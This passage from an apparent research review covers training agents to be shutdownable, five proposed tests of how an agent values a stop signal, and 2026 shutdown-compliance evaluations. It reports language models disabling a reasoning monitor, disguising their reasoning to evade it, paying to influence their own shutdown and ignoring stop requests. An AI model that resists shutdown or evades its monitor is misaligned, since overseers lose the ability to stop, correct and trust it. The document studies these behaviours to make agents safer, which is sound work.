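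Where fruit was plentiful, agents given a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well as those trained with the transformation, accepting 96% of updates. Where fruit was scarce, they accepted 74%, compared with 95% under the transformation. The rewarded agents also sometimes passed up a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one. The worlds were small, and in the first experiment Hudson tested the agents in the same four layouts used for training, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would behave in unfamiliar situations.

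Hudson's third experiment used three language models without training them. It gave them programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and instructed them to cheat. Another model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down before their code ran if it noticed the cheating. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when they could, but this rate fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to 0.1%.

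Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time and GPT-OSS-120B did so a third of the time, while nearly all the disguised reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5. The transformed prompt also explicitly told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to do it. Their compliance shows that they can follow this instruction, but not which value of the stop signal a model would plan with after training on Hudson's reward. That hasn't been tested in language models.

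### Training agents to vary the length of their runs

POST-agency, in which an agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, has its own training method. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Suppose an agent's best performance earns 1 at either of two lengths, and the trainer halves the reward when the agent repeats a length. Two long runs then earn 1.5, while one long and one short run earn 2. The agent earns more by varying the length and working well in each run.

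The method has two measures of success. Usefulness is how well the agent pursues its goal at each run length, and neutrality is how evenly it spreads its choices across lengths. Thorstad explains that a policy is most neutral when every available length is equally likely. The trainer sets the weights on short and long runs through the penalty, whereas in ordinary training they would depend on how often real stops occur. The trainer needs to run the same situation repeatedly to tell when the agent has repeated itself.

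Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds, and the agents learned to be both useful and neutral. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to larger neural networks and language models. Its grid-world agents were more useful than agents trained on a conventional reward, by 11% with one standard learning algorithm and 18% with another. This is evidence that the training doesn't greatly reduce performance, at least in these worlds.

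*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also fine-tunes two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then gives them a choice unlike those in training, in which they can pay to influence when shutdown occurs. It reports both how likely the models were to pay and how often paying was their most likely choice.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
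|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The training looks almost completely successful on the second measure, but the first matters more for a model that picks its actions at random according to their probabilities. Such a model would still give something up to influence its shutdown in 30% or 23% of cases, whereas an agent that planned with fixed weights would never do so. The training may have taught the models to choose more randomly in general without fully removing their preferences about when they stop.

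### Five tests

A trainer who knows how the stopped episodes entered training can guess which value an agent uses, but hidden causes and incomplete records make the guess unreliable. The agent's choices are better evidence. Five choices in the database example would together reveal both the value and the reading:

- **A side bet on the stop.** The agent names the most it would pay for a ticket that pays 1 if a stop comes.
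- **A choice to checkpoint.** It picks Commit, Checkpoint or Quick.
- **A cheap repair.** It has to carry out Checkpoint with a broken order channel, which it can fix for 1. U_S is −100 if it works on after the operator sends an order.
- **A paid chance to change the stop's probability.** For 5, it can move the job to an operator who sends stops 1% of the time instead of 30%. Both operators stop jobs at random, so a stop says nothing about the disk.
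- **A chance to tie the stop to lucky news.** While it carries out Quick, a coin toss will earn it 10 on heads, whether or not a stop comes. For 1, it can either guarantee a stop on tails or rule one out on tails.

| Agent | Price of the ticket | Plan | Repairs the channel? | Pays to change operators? | Pays to tie the stop to the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual planner, p = 0.3 | 0.3 | Checkpoint | Yes | Yes | No |
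| Never pressed, conditioning | 0 | Commit | No | No | Yes, guarantees a stop on tails |
| Never pressed, intervening | 0 | Commit | No | No | No |
| Always pressed, conditioning | 1 | Quick | Yes | No | Yes, rules out a stop on tails |
| Always pressed, intervening | 1 | Quick | Yes | No | No |
| Set probability q, conditioning | q | Commit if q is below 0.2, Quick if above 0.5, otherwise Checkpoint | Yes, if q is above 1/120 | No | Yes, one or the other |
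| Set probability q, intervening | q | Same as when conditioning | Yes, if q is above 1/120 | No | No |

The ticket measures q most precisely, while the agent's choice of plan only narrows it to a range. Whether the agent repairs the channel shows whether it gives the pressed case any appreciable weight, since the repair adds 120q − 1 to the score and so is worthwhile only when q is above 1/120. The repair test works only if the agent's signal records whether the order was sent, not whether it arrived.

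Only the coin distinguishes an agent that conditions on "not pressed" from one that intervenes to set it. The conditioning agent would give up as much as 5 to guarantee a stop on tails. The factual planner gains nothing by tying stops to the coin, because the coin is worth 5 on average regardless of when stops occur.

An agent with q = 0.3 gives the same answers as the factual planner on the ticket, the plan and the repair. The offer to change operators distinguishes them, because only the factual planner would accept it. A tester could also lower the real probability of a stop to 0.05 and offer the ticket again. The factual planner would then price it at 0.05, while the other agent would still price it at 0.3.

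A language model might answer for reasons unrelated to planning. It might refuse every bet because betting looks improper, or repair the channel because it repairs anything it finds broken. To check for this, the tester could repeat each choice with a different event, such as a power cut with the same 30% chance and the same payoffs. Buying insurance against the power cut but not against the stop is much better evidence that a model uses a special value for the stop signal than never buying insurance at all.

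### What the 2026 evaluations measure

Published shutdown evaluations of language-model agents mostly do not test which value an agent uses for the stop signal in planning. Biyani and colleagues, for example, measured compliance by inserting stop requests into recorded sessions. The highest rate of non-compliance was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. On another set, the overall rate rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of a session to 1.2% for those near the end, and more responses claimed the task was almost finished.

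Without the option to check the sender's signature, the rate for Fable 5 on the first of these sets rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files that the models read while working, where the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 hidden requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A model's failure to stop can therefore reflect uncertainty about who sent the order as well as a tendency to finish the task.

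None of this shows which value a model plans with. A never-pressed agent and an always-pressed agent could both obey every order, and so could a factual planner that had tried and failed to prevent the order. The model also inherits a session that another agent may have recorded, so any working copies in it don't show whether this model would have made them. One response from Kimi K3 comes closer to showing planning. After a warning that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly. An agent that expects a stop might hurry in the same way, but Kimi K3 had already received the order.

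Of these evaluations, only Cullen and colleagues' test closely matches one of the five choices, because it let models give something up to influence when they were shut down. Hudson's models could disable their monitor, and the models that Schlatter and colleagues tested could get around an announced shutdown, both without giving anything up. Those results can show that a model will interfere, but not how much it values interfering. None of the four evaluations offers a side bet on the stop, a choice to checkpoint before an uncertain stop, a repair of the stop mechanism or a way to tie the stop to lucky news.

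A tester could use Biyani and colleagues' method for at least the checkpoint test. The tester could insert a notice that the operator will stop 30% of jobs in the next hour, instead of an order to stop, then let the model continue with working tools. Comparing its working copies at 30% with those at 1% and 90% would show whether its caution follows the real probability. The tester would have to actually run the task, since these benchmark tests replay recorded histories and don't carry out the model's commands.
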